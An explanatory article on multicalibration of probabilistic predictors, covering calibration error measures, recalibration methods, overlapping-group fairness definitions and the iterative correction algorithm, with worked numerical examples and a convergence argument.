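# Multicalibration: correcting a model's predictions across overlapping groups and in light of another party's beliefs

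## What calibrated predictions promise and what they leave out

A model that predicts probabilities is multicalibrated when its probabilities match the observed frequency of outcomes within each of many groups of cases, which may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea as a protection against unfair predictions. An analyst usually achieves multicalibration by correcting a trained model's outputs using data that was not used in training. The same kind of correction can also account for what a person already believes about each case, so that a doctor can use a model's probability alongside her own judgment. Both uses build on calibration, an older and simpler idea.

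A predictor is a function that takes the available information about a case, such as a patient's record or a loan application, and returns the probability that some yes-or-no outcome will occur. The outcome, written y, is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. We can imagine that each outcome has a true probability, which is the frequency of the event among all cases with exactly the same information, and a predictor would ideally match it. But nobody observes this probability. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that the data contain only the outcomes, so any test of a predictor has to rely on those.

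A predictor p is calibrated if, for every value v it outputs, the outcome occurs in a fraction v of the cases that receive v. In symbols, E[y | p(x) = v] = v, where x is the information about a case, y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average. For example, if a weather forecast is calibrated, it rains on 60% of the days given a 60% chance of rain.

A user can act on calibrated predictions as they stand. Gopalan and Hu give the example of someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by going without one in the rain. If the chance of rain is v, her average loss is 0.1 × (1 − v) with the umbrella and 0.9 × v without it, so she should carry it whenever v is at least 10%. If the forecasts are calibrated, no other rule based on the forecast alone gives a lower average loss, even if the forecasts are far from the true probabilities. The same holds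 for any other decision with any other losses. Now suppose the forecasts are miscalibrated, and it rains on 15% of the days when the forecast is 5%. On those days she leaves the umbrella at home and loses 0.135 on average, whereas she would have lost 0.085 by carrying it.

Calibration is a guarantee about groups of cases that share a forecast. It does not determine a single correct forecast for a given day. Two calibrated predictors can put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and 30%, because each averages over a different set of days.

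### Calibration without accuracy

The simplest calibrated predictor ignores its input. If it rains on half of all days, a forecast of 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. In *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) compare this forecast with a slightly miscalibrated one that outputs 0% or 100% on 99% of days and is always right on those days. On the remaining days, it outputs 49% when the true frequency is 51%, or the reverse. They show that, for any decision, a user of the second predictor never does worse than a user of the constant one, and often does better.

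*Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) helps explain how both extremes can pass the test. Every calibrated predictor is a coarsening of the true probability. It lumps cases together and gives each case the average of its lump. The true probability is the finest such predictor, and the constant one, which lumps everybody together, is the coarsest. A predictor can also be accurate but miscalibrated. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) includes one that separates the two outcomes well but whose probabilities are too high below 50% and too low above it.

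### Measuring the error

To put a number on miscalibration, analysts usually sort the cases into bins by their predictions, for instance ten bins of width 0.1. In each bin they take the gap between the average prediction and the fraction of cases with the outcome. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average size of these gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |observed frequency in bin − average prediction in bin|

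A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against average prediction for each bin. For a calibrated predictor, the points lie on the diagonal.

A tiny change in predictions can greatly change ECE, which matters when two models have similar scores. Suppose two kinds of case are equally common, and one never has the outcome while the other always does. Predicting 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated, but changing the predictions to 0.499 and 0.501 respectively raises the ECE, computed without bins, from 0 to 0.499. Binning does not fix this, since Gopalan and Hu note that in such examples the result can depend heavily on whether the number of bins is odd or even. A smoothed version of ECE replaces the bins with a smoothing kernel, which blends each prediction with its neighbours. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) report both versions for this reason in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing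 Necessary?*

Neither version detects that a predictor is uninformative. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, ranked 21 models on real yes-or-no prediction tasks. The model that always outputs the average rate had the best average rank on a measure related to ECE. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) reports that, on a finite sample, this constant predictor gets a measured error at least as low as the true probabilities do on every previously known calibration measure. This happens because the constant predictor puts all cases in one bin, where sampling noise largely averages out, while informative predictions spread the same cases thinly over many bins.

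Two other scores penalise uninformative predictions. Squared error, also known as the Brier score, is the average of (y − p)². Log loss is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. If an event predicted at 90% occurs, the squared error is 0.01 and the log loss is about 0.11. If it does not occur, they are 0.81 and about 2.30. Squared error on a single case never exceeds 1, whereas log loss grows without limit as q approaches zero, so one confident mistake can dominate the average log loss. Both are strictly proper scores, which means that only the true probabilities minimise their expected value.

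Squared error is the sum of two parts. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each prediction and the frequency of the outcome among the cases that receive it. The refinement part measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases with the same prediction. If the outcome's frequency among those cases is f, they contribute f × (1 − f), which is largest when f is one half and zero when all the cases turn out alike. The constant predictor scores zero on the calibration part and as badly as possible on refinement. A model can therefore have a lower squared error than another despite being worse calibrated, if it tells cases apart much better, as scikit-learn's guide *Probability calibration* points out. Calibration is also harder to achieve with more informative predictions, according to *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026).

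### Ordinary recalibration

Models are often miscalibrated after training. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the large image and text classifiers of their day were overconfident. The average confidence of a 110-layer network was well above its accuracy, while the two nearly matched in an older 5-layer network.

The usual remedy is post-processing. The analyst leaves the trained model, called the base model, unchanged and applies a function g to its outputs, so that a case with prediction p now receives g(p). She fits g on a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases kept out of training. She doesn't use the training data because a model performs better on cases it has learned from than on new ones. Its extreme predictions therefore look better justified on the training data than they are, and a correction fitted there would push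 probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

Three methods are in common use, and two of them work on the log-odds of a prediction, z = log(p / (1 − p)).

Platt scaling replaces z with az + b and converts the result back into a probability, choosing a and b to minimise log loss on the calibration set. Here a stretches or compresses the predictions, and b shifts them all up or down. Fitting two numbers takes little data, but the method assumes that a stretch and a shift can correct the distortion. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) constructs a case in which Platt scaling leaves a predictor miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

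Temperature scaling keeps only the stretch, dividing z by a single fitted number T. With T = 2, a prediction of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1), 10% becomes 25%, and 50% stays at 50%, so the same outcome remains more likely. Guo and colleagues made the method popular for neural networks, though Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace it to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox proposed in 1958.

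Isotonic regression corrects predictions without assuming a formula for the correction. It finds the step function with the least squared error on the calibration set, requiring only that a higher prediction never maps to a lower one. It can therefore correct any distortion that preserves the order of the cases, but it can overfit on small samples. According to the scikit-learn guide, it needs roughly 1,000 cases to perform as well as Platt scaling.

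How much these methods help depends on the base model. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. It scored each by the share of rivals it beat on squared error, and included the uncorrected model as a rival. On yes-or-no image tasks, Platt scaling came first with a share above 0.8, against less than 0.2 for the uncorrected model, but this result comes from only 13 experiments. In 832 experiments with classical models and tabular data, the best method scored about 0.6, only slightly above the uncorrected model's score of about 0.5. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that Platt scaling improved log loss in only 49.8% of instances, and that the strongest models seldom gained from any correction. This may be partly because setting aside a calibration set leaves the base model with fewer cases to train on. The details of the method also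 matter, since Berta and colleagues found that Platt scaling made the predictions of classical tabular models worse when it was applied to the raw probabilities instead of the log-odds.

All three methods share a limit, whatever their settings. The function g takes only the prediction as input, so it applies the same curve to everyone, and two people with the same prediction before the correction still have the same prediction after it. Berta and colleagues describe this limit by splitting squared error into calibration and refinement. This kind of post-processing can reduce the calibration part, but it can never improve refinement, and it makes refinement worse if it merges predictions that used to differ.

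### A thousand people at 30%

Suppose a predictor gives each of 1,000 people a 30% chance of developing some disease, and 300 of them develop it. The predictor is perfectly calibrated at 30%. Now suppose the same people fall into two groups, one of 400 and one of 600.

| | People | Prediction | Cases of disease | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 400 | 30% | 180 | 45% |
| Everyone else | 600 | 30% | 120 | 20% |
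| All | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 30% |

Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk for each of 1,000 patients. The risk is 45% in a group of 400 of them and 20% among the other 600. The prediction matches the average risk across all 1,000, but it is 15 percentage points too low for the group and 10 points too high for the rest. If a treatment is worth its side effects only above a risk of 40%, a doctor who relies on the model will treat none of the patients, including the 400 in the higher-risk group.

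No single curve can fix this, because both groups received the same prediction. A curve can only move everyone from 30% to some other value c, which makes the average squared error 0.21 + (c − 0.3)². That error is lowest at c = 0.3, the original prediction. Raising everyone to 45% would match the actual rate of the 400 but leave the other 600 with a prediction more than twice theirs. A correction that uses group membership as well as the prediction can assign 45% to the 400 and 20% to the 600, which reduces the average squared error from 0.21 to 0.195.

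Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call this kind of hidden error grouping loss, meaning the spread of true probabilities among cases that share a prediction. In their more extreme example, a predicted cancer risk of 60% is right on average for a set of patients, but everyone in one subgroup has cancer and only 20% of another subgroup do. Nobody can compute the full grouping loss, because nobody observes the true probabilities. Any division into groups gives a lower bound on it, which in the earlier example is the difference of 0.015. A finer division might reveal more of the loss.

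Much then depends on which groups are examined. They may be defined by traits such as age, sex or medical history. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a lender that gives every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The predictions are calibrated for the community, but the lender still turns away members who would have repaid. In health care, Hansen and colleagues cite a 2019 study of a system for selecting high-risk patients. The system's calibration errors differed by race, which may have affected who received care.

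The 400 may also be the patients whom a doctor had judged likely to fall ill before she saw the model's output. Jessica Hullman, in a 2024 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, observes that calibration is enough for good decisions only if the decision-maker knows nothing beyond the prediction. This doctor has examined the patients, and 30% is too low for those she was already worried about and too high for the others. A correction can account for this by treating her beliefs as another way to sort patients into groups.

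## Defining multicalibration, choosing the groups and measuring the error

A doctor's opinion sorts patients into groups just as age or sex does, and the requirement on the predictor is the same in each case. In every group G of a chosen collection, and at every value v that the predictor p outputs, the outcome should occur in a fraction v of the cases. Noarov and Roth (2023), in *The Scope of Multicalibration*, write this as

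E[y | p(x) = v, x in G] = v

The cases that belong to one group and receive about the same prediction form a cell. In the earlier example of a thousand people at 30%, the group of 400 is one cell, and the predictor fails there. The other 600 people don't need to be listed as a separate group, because a prediction that is right on average for everyone who receives it, and for the group's members among them, must also be right on average for the rest.

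No finite sample can show that the two sides of the equation are exactly equal, so working definitions allow some error. These definitions differ mainly in how they treat small cells.

### Tolerance and rare cells

The original definition, by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, allows an error of α in two ways. An analyst may set aside up to a fraction α of each group, and in every cell of the remainder, the average prediction must lie within α of the average true probability. A predictor is α-multicalibrated if it meets this condition in every group of the collection. In a large enough cell, the observed frequency comes close to the average true probability.

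The cases to set aside are chosen by dividing the predictions into bins of width λ and ignoring any cell that holds less than a fraction αλ of its group. If α and λ are both 0.1 and the group has 1,000 members, cells with fewer than 10 people are ignored. There are only ten bins, so these cells hold fewer than 100 people in total, within the permitted 10%. In every other cell, the average prediction must be accurate to within 10 percentage points, even if the cell is a very small part of the whole population.

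This strictness prevents a predictor from passing by spreading a group's members over many slightly different predicted values. If the rule instead limited each cell's total error relative to the whole population, every such cell would pass, however wrong its predictions were, because it would contain only a few people.

Much of the later literature uses a weighted form, which Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022) set out in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*. For every group and every weight function w in some chosen family, it requires

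|E[c(x) · w(p(x)) · (y − p(x))]| ≤ α

Here c(x) is 1 if the case belongs to the group and 0 if it does not, and w(p(x)) is a weight that depends only on the prediction. If w is 1 for predictions between 30% and 40% and 0 for all others, the expression is the average error in one cell multiplied by that cell's share of the whole population.

Rare cells therefore count for little. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population, and a fifth of its members are in a cell where the predictions are 30 points too low. The cell holds 1% of the population, so its weighted error is only 0.003, and the predictor passes at a tolerance of 0.01. The same predictor fails under the 2018 definition with α = 0.1, because the cell is too large a part of its group to set aside. But a cell that holds only 0.5% of its group does not count at all under the 2018 definition with the bins above, while it still counts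 a little under the weighted form.

The weighted form can match the protection of the 2018 definition only if its tolerance is very small. In the example, the smallest cell that matters is 1% of a group that makes up 5% of the population, or 0.05% of all cases. An error of 10 points there adds 0.00005 to the weighted error. An analyst would need an enormous sample to estimate the weighted error that precisely, which is a practical reason for letting rare cells count less.

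Recent theoretical work adds up the errors of a group's cells before looking for the worst group. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) sums the absolute weighted errors over all the values a predictor outputs, and *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) builds its measure from the ECE of each group. Summing also prevents the evasion described above, because many small errors in the same group add up to a large one.

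### Weaker and stronger conditions

If w is 1 for every prediction, the weighted form reduces to multiaccuracy, which requires only that the average prediction in each group match the average outcome. Multicalibration implies multiaccuracy, up to a somewhat larger tolerance, but the reverse does not hold. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a group whose members all have a true probability of one half. A predictor that outputs 100% for half of them and 0% for the others is multiaccurate for this group because its average is right. But the outcome occurs in half of the cases at each prediction level, so every prediction is off by 50 percentage points.

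Multiaccuracy thus allows a model to be badly overconfident within a group. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues show that one additional condition prevents this on average. It uses the prediction itself as the weight:

E[c(x) · p(x) · (y − p(x))] ≈ 0

In the example, the members with a prediction of 0% contribute nothing to this expression. Those with a prediction of 100% make up half the group and have an average error of −0.5, so the expression comes to −0.25 within the group, and the predictor fails. In general, the condition makes the average of p² in a group equal to the average of p times the true probability. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of p² cannot exceed the average squared true probability. Multiaccuracy makes the average prediction equal the average true probability, so the predictions cannot be more spread out within the group than the true probabilities are.

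Weighting by higher powers of the prediction adds conditions, and each one rules out more ways for errors at different prediction levels to cancel. Full multicalibration uses a separate weight for each interval of predictions, so errors in different intervals cannot cancel.

Swap multicalibration is stronger still. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023) define it in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*. For ordinary multicalibration, one takes each group, averages its error over all the predicted values, and reports the largest average. For the swap version, one takes each predicted value, finds the group with the largest error there, and averages those maxima:

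ordinary error = max over groups of ( average over v of |E[c(x)(y − v) | p(x) = v]| )

swap error = average over v of ( max over groups of |E[c(x)(y − v) | p(x) = v]| )

The swap error can be much larger than the ordinary multicalibration error. Suppose a predictor outputs ten values equally often, and the collection has ten groups, each containing half the cases at every value. The predictions for each group are right at nine values and 10 percentage points too low at the tenth, which is a different value for each group. At that value, the group contributes 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. Averaged over all ten values, its error is 0.005, and so is the ordinary multicalibration error. But at every value the predictions are too low for some group, so the swap error is 0.05, ten times as large.

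A low ordinary error ensures that each group is well calibrated at most predicted values, but the exceptions can differ from group to group. In the example, the exceptions together cover all ten values, so no prediction is safe to use for every group. A low swap error ensures that at most values no group in the collection has a large error.

The distinction often makes no difference in practice, because the 2018 correction algorithm already produces swap-multicalibrated predictions. Gopalan and colleagues also show that rounding the outputs of any multicalibrated predictor makes it swap multicalibrated, but with a much weaker guarantee. If the ordinary error is α and the rounding grid has width δ, the swap error is at most 2√(α/δ) + δ. For example, if α is one in a million and δ is 0.01, the bound is 0.03.

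The choice also affects how hard it is to check a finished model. If there are only twenty groups, an analyst can compute either error directly. If the groups are all those that small decision trees can define, there are too many to list, so she has to use a learning algorithm to search for the worst one. For a predictor with m values, Okoroafor estimates the swap error with 2m searches, while the corresponding method for the ordinary error needs 2^m. With 20 values, that is 40 searches versus about a million. The ordinary error is harder to estimate because a single group must have the largest total error across all values. Predictions for that group may be too high at some values and too low at others, so the method tries every combination of signs. Okoroafor proves that even approximating the ordinary error is NP-hard in general, so a method that is always fast is very unlikely to exist.

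### Equal error rates are a different demand

Many fairness criteria compare error rates between groups. One, called balance, requires that cases with the same outcome receive the same average prediction in every group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use an example about rain to explain why they did not build on balance.

An algorithm forecasts rain a year ahead for ten winter days in each of two cities. It gives every day in city A an 80% chance of rain and every day in city B a 20% chance. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated in both cities, but they violate balance, because the dry days had an average forecast of 80% in A and 20% in B. If tourists stay away whenever the forecast is above 50%, A loses visitors on both of its dry days and B loses none on its eight dry days. A's mayor could complain that her city's dry days were just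 as dry as B's, but a year ahead, nothing distinguished A's two dry days from its eight wet ones, so no forecaster could have treated them differently.

An analyst checks multicalibration by sorting cases by what was known when the predictions were made, whereas checking balance requires sorting them by outcome, which was not yet known. The two conditions conflict except in special cases, such as when the outcome is equally common in every group, and even the true probabilities usually violate balance.

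Another example in the paper is a company that predicts genetic disorders. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, and lowering their predicted risk to equalise error rates would only mislead them. The company should not rely on ancestry alone either. Multicalibration requires accurate predictions for the groups that can be identified within each population, even if one population has a higher rate of false alarms.

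This argument relies on the true probabilities as the standard of fairness, which is open to dispute. If past discrimination has lowered a community's wages, its members may really be less likely to repay a loan, and a multicalibrated predictor will reproduce that difference. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that a lender or regulator might then choose to depart from the true probabilities. They also note that multicalibration offers little protection when the data contain little information about each person. If a lender knows only which community applicants belong to, it can't identify smaller groups within that community to check.

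### Choosing the groups

The simplest collection consists of groups defined by named traits. Hansen and colleagues used between 10 and 20 overlapping groups for each dataset. For income data from a US census survey, these included seniors and multiracial people. For product reviews, the groups were based on whether the text contained words such as "book" or "food". Some groups combined traits, such as Black women or married people over 60.

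Combinations of traits matter because a predictor can be calibrated for each trait separately and still be wrong for every combination. Suppose the four subgroups below are equally large and a model predicts 30% for everyone.

| True frequency | Over 60 | 60 or younger |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 40% | 20% |
| Men | 20% | 40% |

The model is calibrated for women, men, older people and younger people, since the frequency in each group is 30%. But it is off by 10 points for every combination of sex and age.

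The original proposal goes well beyond a list of traits to cover every group that some class of simple functions can identify, such as all groups defined by a combination of four attributes or by a small decision tree. With 50 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 3.7 million groups that fix the values of four of them, and many would have nothing to do with race or sex. In the case of the lender that gives a whole community the same low chance of repayment, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that a multicalibrated predictor has to be accurate for the community's creditworthy members too, if a simple function can pick them out.

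The class of groups has to be limited, because multicalibration over all possible groups would require perfect predictions. Hansen and colleagues point out that the cases a model gets wrong are themselves a group. The 300 people who developed the disease in the earlier example are also a group. The outcome occurs in all of them, so a predictor calibrated for that group would have to give each of them a 100% chance of developing the disease.

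Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who looks at the outcomes and finds a set of people who did better than predicted. The model may have overlooked something about them, or they may just have been lucky. The researchers hold the model responsible only if someone could have identified the set efficiently from the data available beforehand. Restricting the groups to simple functions of that data excludes most such sets, because a random collection of people has no short description in terms of the data.

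Naming the groups is often difficult in industry. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), which describes a correction system built at Meta, reports that engineers often have no settled list of groups to protect, that definitions change with the law and company policy, and that some teams only want a more accurate model. Engineers instead give the system a list of features, such as age and country, and it checks for miscalibration in any group that decision trees can form from them. This saves work, but nobody explicitly decides which groups deserve protection.

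In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), also at Meta, generate their evaluation groups at random. Their procedure starts with the whole population, picks a random feature, splits the cases at its median and keeps a random half. It repeats this until any further split would leave fewer than a minimum number of cases, typically ten. Every set along the way becomes a group, and the procedure restarts from the whole population until it has, for example, 1,000 groups.

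Any such scheme needs a minimum group size. Lowering the minimum extends protection to smaller minorities but leaves less data for each estimate. If the minimum is 0.5% of the data, a group needs at least 1,000 cases in a dataset of 200,000, but only 50 in a dataset of 10,000. Fifty cases spread evenly over ten bins leave five in each cell.

### Measuring the error on a sample

The most common measure is the worst-group calibration error, which is the largest ECE in any group. Hansen and colleagues chose the maximum because an average would depend on the groups' sizes and how much they overlap. They computed the ECE with ten bins.

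On small samples, ECE and its smoothed version can lead to different conclusions. In one test, Hansen and colleagues applied a correction method to a decision tree's predictions from a US survey of medical spending. The worst-group ECE fell from 0.261 to 0.156, but the smoothed error fell only from 0.166 to 0.155, which is within the variation between repeated runs. The gap between the two measures generally shrank as groups grew, and in the datasets with more than 100,000 texts or images, the choice of measure never changed which model performed best. Hansen and colleagues recommend the smoothed version.

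Neither version removes the effect of chance. Suppose a cell has 50 cases and a prediction of 30%, which is exactly right. On average 15 cases will have the outcome, but the standard deviation is √(50 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 3.2 cases, which is 6.5 percentage points. The observed frequency will miss the prediction by about 5 points on average, and about one such cell in six will be off by 10 points or more.

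Taking a maximum makes this worse, because it picks out the cell with the largest chance error. The table shows roughly how large the biggest gap will be if every cell has 50 cases and a correct prediction of 30%.

| Number of cells | Typical largest gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points |
| 20 | 14 points |
| 100 | 18 points |
| 1,000 | 22 points |

These figures assume that the cells share no cases. When groups overlap, their gaps tend to move together, so the maximum grows more slowly.

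ECE averages the error over a group's cells, but small samples also inflate it. If a group of 50 has predictions spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a perfectly calibrated model will have an ECE of about 14 points, because each of the ten bins holds only five cases.

Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the effect in *ProbabilityBench*, a set of simulated tasks for which they know the exact probability of every outcome. In two of these tasks, on peer review and loan defaults, they measured the multicalibration error of the true probabilities themselves, using ten bins and about 50 groups. The real error is zero, but their estimate was positive at every sample size and shrank as the sample grew. They used the weighted form of the error, in which small cells count for less, so weighting does not remove the problem.

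Meta's multicalibration error deals with chance by comparing each group's error with the amount of noise to expect in it. Guy and colleagues first sort the cases of a group by prediction. For every run of neighbouring cases, they add up the differences between outcome and prediction and divide the total by the size of the group. The largest absolute result is the Kuiper statistic, a classical measure that needs no bins. They then divide it by the noise level

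σ = √(Σ p(x)(1 − p(x))) ÷ n

where the sum covers the n cases in the group. This is the standard deviation of the group's average error if the predictions are right. The multicalibration error is the largest of these ratios over all groups. Guy and colleagues then multiply it by the noise level of the full population, which puts it back on a scale comparable with ordinary calibration error.

In a large, perfectly calibrated group, the ratio of the Kuiper statistic to the noise averages about 1.6. Tax and colleagues give the example of two models that both have a Kuiper statistic of 0.05, which is 20 times the noise for the first but only twice the noise for the second. If every prediction were 30%, the first model's sample would contain about 34,000 cases and the second's about 340. Only the larger sample provides strong evidence of miscalibration.

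The division can change whether recalibration appears to help, as an experiment by Guy and colleagues shows. They trained a model to predict whether Californian households own a tablet computer, using survey data on about 134,000 households, and then recalibrated it with isotonic regression. Over the whole test population, the Kuiper statistic fell from 0.057 to 0.004. But without the division, the largest statistic in any group rose from 0.41 to 0.53. Chance alone would produce about 0.2 of each figure, which implies that the groups concerned held the equivalent of about 15 households or fewer. With the division, the multicalibration error fell from 0.057 to 0.017.

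The measure can also reveal errors that an overall check misses. In a smaller test on 10,680 households in Orange County, the recalibrated model looked well calibrated for the population as a whole, with a Kuiper statistic of 0.0138 where chance alone would give about 0.0144. Yet in the worst group, the statistic was 4.5 times the noise level. A high ratio is partly to be expected, because the measure takes the largest of many ratios, and some will be high by chance. For 1,000 large calibrated groups with no cases in common, the highest ratio would typically be around 3.7. An analyst can estimate what chance would produce for her own groups by drawing artificial outcomes from the model's predicted probabilities and recomputing the measure many times.

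Dividing by the noise can make a large error in a small group seem less serious than a small error in a large group. Suppose all predictions are about 30%, and they are 20 points too low in a group of 100 people and 3 points too low in a group of 10,000. The ratios are about 4.4 and 6.5, so the larger group scores worse, although the error in the smaller one is nearly seven times as big. Guy and colleagues acknowledge that small groups receive less weight when miscalibration is severe, and expect users to fix the large groups before turning to finer problems. An auditor concerned about a small minority would also need to see the 20-point gap itself and the group's size.

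## The basic correction procedure and why it ends

If an analyst finds a cell whose predictions are 20 points too low, she can raise them by 20 points. The 2018 algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues does little more than repeat this repair. Groups overlap, so raising the predictions for one group can make them too high for another group that shares some of its members. The repairs still end, because each one reduces the average distance between the predictions and the true probabilities, and that distance cannot fall below zero.

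### The steps

The analyst chooses the groups, a tolerance α and a set of levels, such as ten intervals of width 0.1. She then works through the calibration set as follows.

1. Round the predictions to the levels, so that many cases share each one.
2. Go through every group and every level, skipping any cell that holds too small a share of its group.
3. In each remaining cell, compare the average prediction with the observed frequency of the outcome. If they differ by more than α, add the difference to every prediction in the cell, cutting off results below 0 or above 1.
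4. Record the group, the level and the size of the shift.
5. Repeat with the new predictions until a complete pass finds no cell that is off by more than α.

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues starts with a prediction of 50% for everyone, while an analyst who wants to correct a trained model starts with that model's predictions. The algorithm uses the levels only to sort cases while it runs, then rounds at the end by giving every case in a level that level's average prediction.

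New cases have no outcomes yet, so the analyst corrects their predictions with the recorded list of shifts. She starts with the base model's prediction and goes through the list in order, applying each shift if the case belongs to the recorded group and its current prediction lies in the recorded level. Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025), in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL*, publish code that works this way. The code repeatedly picks a group at random and shifts the level with the largest error if that error exceeds the tolerance. It stops when the number of checks in a row without a shift equals the number of groups. Because it can pick the same group more than once, it may stop before checking them all.

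### Four blocks and seven shifts

Suppose a population has four blocks of equal size: people in neither A nor B, with a true rate of 10%; people in A only, with 30%; people in B only, with 30%; and people in both, with 50%. The base model predicts 30% for everyone, and the analyst checks three groups: A, B and everyone. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume she knows the exact rate in every cell, treats each distinct prediction as a level and allows almost no error. The last column gives the mean squared distance between the predictions and the true rates.

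| Shift | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.0200 |
| 1. A at 30% to 40% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 40% | 0.0150 |
| 2. B at 40% to 50% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 50% | 0.0125 |
| 3. A at 40% to 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 0.0100 |
| 4. Everyone at 30% to 23.3% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 50% | 0.0067 |
| 5. A at 23.3% to 30% | 23.3% | 30% | 23.3% | 50% | 0.0056 |
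| 6. B at 23.3% to 30% | 23.3% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 0.0044 |
| 7. Everyone at 23.3% to 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 0 |

The first shift raises the predictions for A to 40%, the average of 30% and 50%. This improves the predictions for the people in both groups but worsens them for the people in A only, whose 30% was correct. The predictions are also no longer calibrated over the whole population. They were before the shift, because the overall rate is 30%, but the people who remain at 30% have an average rate of only 20%.

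The second shift calibrates the predictions for B but makes them miscalibrated for A. It moves the people in both groups to 50%, so the only people in A still at 40% are those outside B, and that prediction is 10 points too high for them. After the third shift, the predictions are calibrated for both A and B, but the fourth, which corrects the predictions for everyone at 30%, makes them miscalibrated for both groups again. Even so, every shift reduces the squared distance.

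The procedure separates the people in both groups from the others, even though the analyst never checked them as a group of their own. It can do this because a person's current prediction depends on the earlier shifts. After the first shift, for example, the members of B at 40% are exactly the people who also belong to A.

This is also why the order matters when the analyst replays the list. A new person who is only in A goes from 30% to 40%, back to 30%, down to 23.3% and back up to 30%, which is correct. A new person in both groups goes from 30% to 40%, then to 50%, and stays there. If the analyst looked up every shift by the original prediction of 30%, only the first and fourth shifts would apply to the person in both groups, who would end up at 33.3%.

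### Why the squared error always falls

Take any cell and let d be the average of y − p(x) in it, which is the gap between the observed frequency and the average prediction. Adding d to every prediction changes the cell's average squared error to

E[(y − p(x) − d)²] = E[(y − p(x))²] − 2d × E[y − p(x)] + d²

The average of y − p(x) is d, so the last two terms come to −2d² + d² = −d². If the cell contains a share m of the population, the squared error of the whole predictor falls by m × d². *Uncertain*, Roth's draft textbook, proves this identity for a shift of the entire population, and the same algebra holds for any cell. In the table, the first shift moves the predictions for half the population by 10 points and lowers the squared error by 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. The fourth moves the predictions for three quarters of the population by 6.7 points and lowers the squared error by about 0.0033.

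Squared error is the squared distance from the true rates plus a term for the randomness of the outcomes, which no predictor can remove. A correction therefore lowers both by the same amount. In the example this term is 0.19, so the squared error falls from 0.21 to 0.19 while the squared distance falls from 0.02 to 0. Cutting off predictions at 0 and 1 never increases either quantity, since the true rates also lie in that range.

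The number of shifts is limited because each one has a minimum size. The procedure changes a cell only if the gap exceeds α, and it skips cells that hold less than αλ of their group, where λ is the width of a level. If the smallest group makes up a share γ of the population, then every shift lowers the squared error by at least

αλγ × α² = α³λγ

Suppose α and λ are both 0.1 and the smallest group is 5% of the population. Each shift then lowers the squared error by at least 0.000005. If the procedure starts by predicting 50% for everyone, its squared distance from the true probabilities is at most 0.25, so it ends after at most 50,000 shifts. It usually needs far fewer, because most cells are larger than the minimum and many gaps are much larger than the tolerance. The limit does not depend on the number of groups, although checking more groups makes each pass slower.

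The limit on the number of steps is also lower when the starting model is more accurate. *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) proves, for a variant of the procedure, that the limit is proportional to the starting model's squared error. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) extends the argument to outcomes with C possible classes and a tolerance ε. The squared error starts at no more than 2 and falls by at least ε²/C per step, so the procedure takes at most 2C/ε² steps. The version in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (2023) stops for the same reason.

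The limit on shifts also keeps the finished predictor simple. However complicated the true probabilities are, reproducing the predictor takes only a test of group membership, a level and an amount for each shift. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, trace the idea to a 2009 theorem by Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan that for any function, however complex, there is a simple one that a given class of tests cannot distinguish from it. The 2009 version of the procedure shifts whole groups, which yields multiaccuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues obtained multicalibration by shifting one cell at a time.

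### The order of the shifts and the errors that remain

A predictor can pass the final check and still contain large errors. If the analyst in the example had used a tolerance of 7 points and made the shifts in the order shown, she would have stopped after the third, because the only remaining gap, for everyone predicted at 30%, was 6.7 points. People who belong to neither group would still have had a prediction of 30%, three times their true rate.

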